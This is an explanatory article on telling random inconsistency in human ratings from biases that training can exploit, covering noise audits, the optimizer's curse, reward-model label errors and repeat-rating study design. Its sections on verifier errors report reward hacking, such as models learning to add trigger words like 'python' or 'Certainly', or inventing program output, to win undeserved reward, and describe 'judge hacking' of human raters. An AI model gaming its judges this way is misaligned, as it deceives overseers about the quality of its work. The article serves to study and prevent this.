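# Telling random inconsistency in human ratings from bias that an optimizer can exploit

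## Occasion noise, bias and exploitable error

People who judge the same item twice often give different verdicts. Psychologists have studied this inconsistency in judges, doctors and insurance underwriters. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers use human judgments of AI systems' answers to compare and train those systems. Random inconsistency makes the judgments less precise. Inconsistency that depends on some feature of the answers can do more harm, because a system trained on the judgments may learn to produce that feature.

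A rater might score an AI-written answer 70 out of 100 on Monday and give the same answer 55 on Friday. She may have been in a better mood on Monday, or read too fast to notice a wrong figure. The answer's very confident tone may have won her over when she was in a hurry but not when she had time. Both scores may also be far too high, by more than the 15 points between them. The two scores are consistent with all of these explanations. Averaging more scores would cancel out the effect of her mood, but it would not correct an error that makes every score too high.

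### Bias, noise and the error equation

A rater is a person who judges items, such as answers written by an AI system. A verdict is the score, label, or choice between two items that a rater gives. An occasion is one sitting at which a rater judges an item. Bias is the average error of verdicts, and averaging more verdicts does not remove it. Noise is the scatter of verdicts around their average.

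This use of "bias" and "noise" comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their central equation is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose experts check the answer line by line and put its true quality at 50. The two verdicts are then wrong by +20 and +5, so the bias is their average error, +12.5. Each verdict lies 7.5 points from the pair's average of 62.5, so noise² is 56.25. The mean squared error is (400 + 25) / 2 = 212.5, which equals bias² plus noise² (12.5² + 7.5²). If the experts had put the true quality at 80, the bias would be −17.5 and the mean squared error 362.5, but noise² would still be 56.25.

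You can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but not bias. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates this with teams at a shooting range. Someone who sees only the back of the target, which has no bull's-eye on it, can tell which teams scatter their shots, but can't tell whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye or well to the side.

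Bias and noise count equally in mean squared error. Slides from the National Academies compare a group of estimates with a bias of 3.16 and no noise with a group that has no bias and a noise of 3.16; the mean squared error is about 10 in both. Averaging n independent verdicts divides the noise of a single verdict by the square root of n but leaves the bias unchanged. Kahneman told Cowen (2018), in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, that a dozen underwriters assessing the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias, though about 29% of the noise would in fact remain.

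Psychologists also use "bias" for a mental mechanism that inclines a person to one kind of mistake. Kahneman distinguished this from the statistical sense in his interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) explain in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer specialists, that a psychological bias adds to statistical bias if people broadly share it, and to noise if it differs from person to person. The +12.5 above is the average error of one rater on one answer. If she alone favors a confident tone, that preference is part of the bias in her own verdicts and part of the noise in the verdicts of a hundred raters.

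### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the whole scatter of verdicts on the same item, across everyone who might have judged it, system noise. They divide it into three parts:

- Level noise is differences between raters in how high they score on average. One rater's scores average 70 and another's 58 on the same hundred answers.
- Stable pattern noise is lasting differences between raters in how they respond to particular items. Two raters with the same average disagree every time about answers that use bullet points.
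- Occasion noise is variation in one rater's verdicts on the same item from one occasion to another. The 70 and the 55 are an instance, at least until someone finds a cause for the difference.

Their squares add up in the same way as before:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Wahid and colleagues give a shorter version, with level noise and a single term for pattern noise, which includes occasion noise. Splitting that term gives the line above. With invented values of 6, 8 and 5 points, where the 5 is occasion noise, the sum is 36 + 64 + 25 = 125, and system noise is about 11.2 points. If every rater became perfectly consistent from day to day, system noise would fall only to 10. Because the terms are squared, a moderate component adds little to the total once a larger one is present. Raters on a team can therefore contradict themselves noticeably even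 when most of the team's disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

Published work sometimes confuses the kinds of noise. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, define pattern noise in a table as an interaction between judge and case, but in their running text they equate it with the consistency of a single professional over time, a description that fits only occasion noise. Their review does include a clear example of occasion noise, a survey in which Rutkow and colleagues gave surgeons the same surgical cases more than once. Fewer than 10% of the answers changed for only 2 of the 19 test cases, while 20% to 29% changed for 8 cases and more than 40% changed for one. Scores on a continuous scale can vary much more. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the completion time of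 the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

### The noise audit

In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to people who do the same job, has them judge each case independently, and measures how far their verdicts differ. Kahneman's interest in noise began with an audit at an insurance company. The company wrote up routine but expensive cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and its underwriters each read them and set a premium in dollars. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, 48 underwriters took part.

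The audit took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their average of $13,100. (By the same measure the rater's 70 and 55 differ by 24%.) Executives at the company expected a difference of about 10%. So did most of the 828 senior executives from various industries whom Kahneman and his co-authors later asked, according to Arnold Kling's review of the book for Econlib. The median difference between underwriters was 55%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median of 43% for the company's claims adjusters, who estimate payouts. Kahneman gave Cowen somewhat different figures in conversation, 50% and 58%. All of these figures are at least four times what the executives expected. Kahneman told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making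 a judgment*, that the organisation had been completely unaware of the problem.

An audit of this design measures system noise. Since each underwriter prices a case only once, the results cannot show how much of the 55% would have appeared if the same underwriter had priced the case on two different days. To isolate occasion noise, the same person has to judge the same case again, and "Estimating how much of the variance is occasion noise" covers the calculation. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) have since applied the idea to the human labels that researchers use to score AI systems, in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*.

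### Exploitable error

An optimizer is any process that selects or trains outputs to receive better verdicts, such as training an AI system on raters' scores or generating twenty answers and keeping the one a rater likes best. An error is exploitable if it depends on a feature an optimizer can supply and raises the verdict without raising quality. If confident answers are more often correct, a rater who scores them higher for that reason is using evidence. Favoring a confident tone is an error only when it raises the score above what the content deserves.

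*Noise* has no term for error that an optimizer can exploit, because the book is about how large errors are and how they scatter. The nearest idea in AI research is judge hacking, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as a failure in which advanced systems learn to exploit the prior beliefs, intuitions and biases of their human judges. People can already exploit judges in this way. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued for opposing answers before a human judge, and the researchers sorted the judges' mistakes by type. These included cases where the dishonest debater appealed to a judge's false intuition and cases where the judge decided on superficial behaviour.

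Exploitable error cuts across the division into bias and noise. Suppose that a rater scores everything five points lower on rainy days. The shift is systematic and has a known cause, yet no answer can produce it, because no answer can make it rain. A shift that comes from an answer's confident tone is different, since a system can write every answer in that tone. Errors of both sorts can turn up under any heading in the two equations:

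| Component | An optimizer can use it | An optimizer cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | All raters overrate a confident tone | Lenient instructions lead all raters to score too high |
| Level noise | One rater overrates a confident tone, so her average is high on a batch full of confident answers | One rater is generous with everything |
| Stable pattern noise | One rater overrates a confident tone and another ignores it | One rater marks down every answer about tax, and the user's question sets the topic |
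| Occasion noise | A rater overrates a confident tone only when hurried | A rater scores everything lower when it rains |

"Which rater errors an optimizer can use" takes up what optimization does with each.

Calling an error "random" often means only that nobody recorded its cause, which explains the odd-looking entry for the hurried rater. The encyclopedia entry *Statistical Noise* treats the error term of a regression as a stand-in for the variables left out of the model. The Conversation gives an example from Kahneman's book in which a fingerprint analyst calls a print a match on one day and inconclusive on another. The change is noise if the analyst had only the print to go on, but bias if someone had told the analyst in between that the ballistics evidence pointed elsewhere. An auditor who had only the two verdicts would count both cases as noise.

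The same thing can happen in a log of ratings. Suppose a rater scores several hundred answers, all with a true quality of 55. Half sound confident and half sound plain, and she reads half of each kind in a hurry. Her scores average 70 for confident answers read in a hurry and 55 for each of the other three groups. If the log records neither tone nor reading time, the extra 15 points look like unexplained scatter. If it records only reading time, hurried scores average 62.5 and unhurried ones 55, which looks like a harmless effect of her working conditions. Only a log that records both shows that hurry adds 15 points to confident answers and none to plain ones. An optimizer cannot make the rater hurry, but if it always uses a confident tone, it gains the 15 points whenever she does.

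What counts as noise depends on which causes the researchers recorded. They can find that raters are inconsistent without knowing whether the inconsistency is harmless.

### Four cases

The four teams at the shooting range covered every combination of tight or scattered and centred or off-centre shots. One rater's repeated verdicts fall into four similar cases. In the table, she judges an answer with a true quality of 50 on four occasions.

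| Case | Verdicts | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 50, 51, 49, 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Consistent and wrong | 65, 66, 64, 65 | +15 | 0.5 | 225.5 |
| Inconsistent without direction | 40, 60, 55, 45 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Inconsistent with direction | 52, 70, 50, 68 | +10 | 82 | 182 |

A consistent and right rater might be checking arithmetic against an answer key. She has little room to vary and little reason to.

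In the pure case of occasion noise, the rater's inconsistency has no direction. She is unsure how much a clumsy but correct explanation deserves, so she scores it too high as often as too low, and her average is exactly right.

Inconsistency that leans in one direction can look much like random inconsistency in the raw scores. Suppose a rater is accurate when she has time, but gives scores of 70 and 68 on two hurried occasions because a confident tone wins her over. Her large errors are all upward. The difference is easier to see when raters choose between answers instead of scoring them. An identical repeat shows the same rater an item again with nothing changed, and the baseline flip rate is the share of these repeats on which the verdict changes. The net shift is the number of flips in one direction minus the number in the other, as a share of all repeated items. Suppose a rater chooses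 between two answers in 100 pairs, sees all the pairs again at the end of a long day, and changes her mind on 20. The baseline flip rate is 20%. If 10 flips go towards the more confident answer and 10 away from it, the net shift is zero. If 17 go towards it and 3 away, the flip rate is still 20%, but the net shift is 14%.

The consistent but wrong rater has the largest error in the table, and repeated measurement cannot detect it. Suppose the answer cites a scientific paper that does not exist, and she never looks up references. She will give it about 65 every time. Her flip rate on repeated pairs could be zero, the same as that of a rater who is always right. Her own impression of her accuracy doesn't help either. Kahneman remarked to Frueh that underwriters never learn whether a premium was correct, yet grow more confident with experience because they begin to agree with themselves. Someone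 has to look up the reference to tell whether her 65 is correct.

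## Which rater errors an optimizer can use

Random noise in verdicts makes selection and training less effective. An exploitable error can do more damage, because an optimizer then favors both quality and the feature that causes the error.

### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose a system writes n answers to a question, a rater scores each of them once, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. Measure quality from the average answer, so that the average is zero, and let quality vary between answers with variance q. Each score is the answer's quality plus random noise with variance e. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

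expected quality of the winner = m(n) × q / √(q + e)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Scores have variance q + e, so the highest of n scores averages m(n) × √(q + e). On average, a fraction q / (q + e) of a high score comes from quality and the rest comes from luck. Multiplying the average highest score by this fraction gives the formula.

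For 16 answers, m is about 1.77. With q = 1, the numbers are:

| Verdicts averaged per answer | Noise variance e | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

An answer picked at random has an expected quality of 0. Even when the noise in a single verdict varies as much as quality does, selection still achieves about 71% of the gain that perfect scores would allow. Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection but can't make selection worse, on average, than a random pick.

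Random error does make the winner look better than it is. With one verdict per answer, the winning score of 2.50 is twice the winner's expected quality. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, because choosing the highest tends to select one whose error was upward.

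The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) raised the expected overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one unit apart, where the highest estimate identifies the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the overestimate is 0.07 and the highest estimate identifies the best option 98% of the time.

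Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the example with 16 answers, that means multiplying each score by q / (q + e), which turns 2.50 into 1.25. If all answers have the same noise variance, the adjustment corrects the developer's expectations without changing which answer wins. Rating the winner again also corrects those expectations, because the noise in the new rating did not affect the selection.

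### A feature that earns points without quality

Now suppose the rater also gives undeserved points for a confident tone, and that tone varies between answers independently of quality. Call the variance of these undeserved points b. The winner's expected quality falls to m(n) × q / √(q + b + e), and the winner collects m(n) × b / √(q + b + e) undeserved points on average. With 16 answers and b = q = 1:

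| Verdicts averaged per answer | Winner's expected quality | Winner's undeserved points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Averaging this rater's verdicts raises the winner's quality, but it raises the winner's undeserved points just as much, because selection on less noisy scores is more accurate for everything that contributes to them. Even with unlimited verdicts from this rater, the winner is no better than with a single verdict from the merely noisy rater above.

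If the feature tends to come with lower quality, selecting the best-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random. For example, if the undeserved points have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, the covariance between quality and score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so higher scores go with slightly lower quality. Averaging four verdicts per answer instead of using one then lowers the expected quality of the best-scoring of 16 answers from −0.19 to −0.21.

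It matters whose verdicts the developer averages. Four verdicts from one rater on separate occasions reduce her occasion noise but not her stable pattern noise. Four raters with different tastes partly cancel each other's pattern noise too. No number of raters cancels an error that all of them share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for panels of AI judges, and the algebra applies equally to people. If the shared error has variance c, each judge's own error has variance u, and there are k judges, then

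variance of the panel's average error = c + u / k

With c = u = 1, the variance is 2 for one judge, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred.

Disagreement within the panel does not reveal this. The expected variance of the judges' scores around their own average is u × (k − 1) / k, which is 0.8 for the five judges whether c is 0, 1 or 100. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to identify the shared error from internal scores alone. If every judge adds ten undeserved points to confident answers, the scores are the same as if those answers were ten points better.

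Panels still help with the errors that judges do not share. Afrin and Shihab tested AI judges on 120 school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than a plain average. The test was hard for any judge because the system that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

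### Random errors slow training down

Most controlled experiments on errors in training use programs as judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a system writes several answers to each question, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

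Suppose these errors strike at random. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Training compares answers to the same question, so its signal comes from J, the difference between the rates at which right and wrong answers pass. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, right answers pass 70% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so J is 0.5, compared with 1 if there were no errors. A rater who randomly picks the worse of two answers 20% of the time has a J of 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) and would contradict herself on 32% of identical repeats (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

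In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same result. At J = 0 the system learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. The paper concludes that random noise changes how fast the system learns but not what it ends up learning, as long as J stays above zero. When the researchers trained a small language model to write Python programs, using randomly corrupted test results, its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below it.

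Developers who know the error rates can also correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a correction that subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J, which makes the reward right on average. In the example above, an acceptance then counts as 1.6 and a rejection as −0.4, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right.

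*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow training. "Rate, not fate" is therefore too optimistic for many real training runs. A developer with a fixed budget may stop before the slower run catches up. Many developers also penalize a system for moving far from its starting point, and training then settles at a compromise that depends on J. The loss varies widely. In one study, random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, though part of that may reflect an unusual training setup. In another, one model lost less than 4 points when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, while a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4.

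### Errors a system can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison between random errors and errors that follow a feature. It defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on other features of the question or answer, as when a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can rise or fall because the system can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

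They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 questions, with four answers to each. Since a computer can check these sums exactly, they could plant errors in the verifier and still measure the models' true accuracy. The table gives accuracy on new questions after training. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

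| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
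| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up near the level that a correct verifier produces. OLMo fell further short of that level, losing 13.5 points when the verifier randomly rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected everything in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

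In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. The verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so training could no longer push the model toward exact ones.

In a collapse, accuracy falls. Models trained with the verifier that accepted "python" began writing out a program and inventing its output, rather than just inserting the word. They gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Adding "Certainly" to the start of an answer left the arithmetic mostly intact. The same broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters.

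The initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided error probably pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Two other quantities predict the harm better. One is the trigger's initial frequency, meaning how often the system produces it before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the trigger are truly better or worse than the rest. An answer's advantage is its correct reward minus the average for answers to the same question, divided by their standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. If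 20 of 100 answers to a question are right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If ten of the answers contain the trigger, the conditional advantage is +0.75 when five of those ten are right and −0.5 when none are.

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo separately with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show how the two quantities combine:

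| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases cause a similar share of false positives at the start, but one leads to a plateau and the other to a collapse. Early in training, right answers are scarce, so a phrase that appears in one answer in eight supplies a large part of the reward. If that phrase tends to appear in bad answers, training reinforces the bad behavior before the good behavior can spread. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage fades as right answers become more common, because most of them lack it. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with the right answers until nearly every answer earns a reward.

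*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that wrong rewards barely matter if the system is very unlikely to produce the affected answers at the start of training. This guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the initial probability must be exponentially smaller. The paper also shows that some errors help. If a system is more likely to give a mediocre answer than an excellent one, underrating the mediocre answer can stop training from getting stuck on it.

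An error is also harder to exploit when its trigger works less reliably. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower than with a correct verifier but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error, and training was close to ideal. Human biases may be unreliable too. For example, raters may overrate a confident tone only when they are in a hurry. Training may not pick up such an unreliable preference if honest attempts earn more reward. However, the models in this experiment could learn to do the sums they were given. When a system faces questions it cannot answer, honest attempts earn less reward, so training is more likely to pick up the error.

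The verifiers in these experiments were programs with planted errors, not people. Errors that nobody planted have given mixed results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with existing software tests that accept some faulty programs. Training did not increase the share of false positives in any of three groups of runs, and in one group the share drifted down. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a study with an AI judge in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the system found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. They also warn that of the 46 studies in their review that trained a system, 44 used a Qwen model. "Repeating the measurement after a model has been trained on the verdicts" covers the evidence from human raters.

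### Errors on close pairs

Developers who train an AI system on human choices usually first train a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a rater would choose. They then use its scores in place of the rater's judgment. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how reward models respond to wrong labels. Wu reversed some of the human choices in a set of 160,800 pairs of AI answers, then trained two kinds of reward model on the data.

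Reversing a random 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs, the usual quality check, by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer fell by half once about 16% of labels were wrong. The larger model's gap fell by half at about 33%.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in score or the 30% with the smallest. The smaller reward model disagreed with an uncorrupted model on 23% of test pairs when the clear pairs were wrong, and on 40% when the close pairs were. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, produced 44% disagreement. This is a problem if raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, as one would expect. However, Wu's test was harsher than ordinary indecision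 because it reversed every label in the selected 30%, while a rater who guessed would get about half of the close pairs right.

Random label errors can also make a reward model rely more on surface features. As the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and the smaller model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The raters' preference for long answers had not changed, but the labels carried less information about what they did prefer, and the model relied more on length. An optimizer could exploit that reliance even though the label errors were random.

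Wu then had the corrupted reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels were wrong, the less the choice improved the answers, and with half the labels reversed it was no better than picking at random. The reward models' own scores for the winners kept rising with the number of answers. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the maximum of more draws is higher even when the draws are pure noise. Wu judged the winners with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, so this comparison would not reveal errors in the original human choices.

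### When some answers draw noisier verdicts

So far, we have assumed that random noise is the same for every answer. But raters may score a clear answer consistently and an ambiguous one very differently each time. This noise doesn't raise or lower scores on average, but an optimizer can increase it by making answers more ambiguous. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies a similar problem with job candidates from two groups, where the decision maker has unbiased estimates of everyone's quality but doesn't know that the estimates are noisier for one group.

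Suppose plain and ambiguous answers have the same average quality, 0, and the same quality variance, 1, but the variance of the rating noise is 0.25 for plain answers and 4 for ambiguous ones. A developer keeps every answer that scores above 2.

| | Plain answers | Ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that scores above 2 | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| Average score of those kept | 2.45 | 3.22 |
| Average quality of those kept | 1.96 | 0.64 |

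Ambiguous answers are five times as likely to pass, and the ones that pass are much worse. A system trained on the answers the developer kept would learn to write ambiguous answers, even though raters do not prefer them on average.

Whether an ambiguous style has an advantage depends on how the developer uses the scores. Training that rewards the average score gives it no advantage. Keeping only the top-scoring answers favors the ambiguous style, as does any pass mark above the average. With a pass mark of −2, plain answers have the advantage, since 96% of them pass compared with 81% of ambiguous ones.

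Averaging reduces this problem, though it doesn't reduce a shared preference for a confident tone. With four verdicts per answer, ambiguous answers are three times as likely as plain ones to score above 2, down from five times. A developer who knows the noise variances can also adjust the scores, and this time the adjustment changes the winner. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, a very high but noisy estimate can lose to a lower, more accurate one. In the example, a plain answer keeps 80% of its score after adjustment and an ambiguous one keeps 20%, so a plain answer that scores 1.5 beats an ambiguous one that scores 3, by 1.2 to 0.6.

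Finding the noise variances requires repeated ratings of both styles of answer. If the rater scores the selected answers again, the average score should fall from 2.45 to 1.96 for the plain ones and from 3.22 to 0.64 for the ambiguous ones.

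## Designing a study that shows raters the same item twice

Having a rater judge the same item twice shows how much her verdict depends on the occasion, but the result is easy to distort. A rater who remembers her first verdict will look more consistent than she is, while one who has learned something since, or who never paid attention, will look noisier. The study's designer must choose which items to repeat, how long to wait, how to disguise the repeats and how many to collect, and each choice can raise or lower the baseline flip rate.

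### Which items to repeat

The items to repeat should be a random sample, chosen without looking at the first verdicts. Repeating the verdicts that look odd would overstate how often raters change their verdicts, because odd verdicts are more likely than others to be slips, and most slips don't recur. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, with independent errors. Her flip rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% on a random sample of pairs, but 90% on the pairs she got wrong the first time and 10% on the pairs she got right.

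Choosing which pairs to repeat based on a rater's first choices can also make her flips look biased. If researchers repeat only the pairs in which she first chose the more confident answer, every flip will be towards the plainer one. The net shift will then equal the flip rate, even if tone has no effect on her.

The difference is just as visible among trained experts. Fingerprint examiners compare a print of unknown origin with one from a known finger and decide whether they match, do not match, or allow no conclusion. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs each after about seven months. They chose some repeats because the examiner had wrongly ruled out a match, and drew others at random from the rest. Examiners repeated 90.3% of their decisions on the random sample of matching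 pairs, but only 30.1% of the 226 decisions that had wrongly ruled out a match.

Pooling the two groups would give 76.9%. But wrong exclusions made up only 6.3% of the first decisions on matching pairs, and weighting them by that share gives 86.5%. Ulery and colleagues kept the groups separate and chose not to report an overall figure. Anyone who oversamples some kind of item should do the same, or weight each kind by its original share.

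Recording each item's difficulty is useful, and the raters themselves seem to be the best judges of it. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had called easy or moderate, but only 69% of those they had called difficult. Outside experts were much worse judges in *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), a study of text labels in which two researchers sorted the texts as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. The two barely agreed on some tasks, and their categories did not explain which texts received inconsistent labels.

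### How long to wait

If a rater remembers her first verdict on some items and simply gives it again, then

measured flip rate = (1 − share remembered) × true flip rate

With a true rate of 25% and 40% of verdicts remembered, the study will report 15%.

Many published figures probably have this problem. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the delay, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two of the papers varied the delay, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from one week to a month. In both, inconsistency grew with the delay.

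A longer wait reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for real changes of mind. The fingerprint data suggest that a week is long enough to reveal most of the inconsistency, at least for material that is hard to memorize. When examiners judged again whether a print was good enough to identify someone, they changed 7.8% of their decisions after a median of 7 days and 10.3% after about seven months. A paragraph of text is probably easier to remember than a smudged print, so one to two weeks is a sensible default for AI-written answers.

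Where practical, a study can randomly assign each repeat to a short or a long delay, such as two days or two weeks. Without random assignment, the effect of time is hard to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analyzed labels that three people gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. They measured agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when the raters labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labeled it more than a day apart. Changing standards could explain the gap, but so could fatigue in the later batches, or raters discussing their labels while working at the same time.

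Raters also drop out during long delays, so a baseline describes only those who came back. Of the 30 people who began the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 finished both rounds. The fingerprint study retested 72 of its original 169 examiners, and those 72 had missed matches somewhat more often in the first test than the other examiners (8.8% against 6.4%).

### Hiding the repeats

A rater who recognizes an item may try to reproduce her first rating, or may suspect that it has returned because she got it wrong. Repeats should therefore look like every other item and appear among new ones, and raters should not be able to scroll back. The consent form can mention that some items may recur without identifying them. Ulery and colleagues did not tell fingerprint examiners that they had seen the prints before, and their software prevented examiners from revisiting earlier decisions.

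Some items are hard to disguise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI systems that store facts about their users, participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. People may well remember answers to their own questions for that long, which would make them look more consistent than they are. It helps to ask raters at the end of a study which items they recognized, then compare flip rates for recognized and unrecognized items.

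When raters choose between two answers, the designer also has to decide whether to keep the same left-right order the second time. Suppose a rater finds 10% of pairs too close to call and always picks the left answer for those, and flips on 20% of the rest. If the order stays the same, she never flips on the close pairs, and her overall flip rate is 18%. Reversing the order makes her flip on all the close pairs, which raises the overall rate to 28%.

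An identical repeat keeps the options in the same order, because reversing them changes the item. But if every repeat keeps the order, a habit of clicking left will look like a stable preference. Keeping the order for most repeats and reversing it for a separate random group solves this. The 10-point gap between 18% and 28% then measures the effect of position. ("Testing whether verdicts shift in one direction" covers repeats with other deliberate changes.) *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two AI answers were, reversed the order in all its repeats. That makes sense for similarity, which shouldn't depend on the order, and the raters remained highly consistent.

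### Why asking for confirmation does not work

Showing raters their earlier choice and asking them to confirm or justify it would be cheaper. Wu tested what such a question would measure. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After 10 of the 20 choices, Wu showed the participant a single answer on a new page, told her she had selected it as the better one, and asked her to explain why. On 4 of these 10 pages, the answer was the one she had just rejected.

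Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed her the answer she had rejected, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

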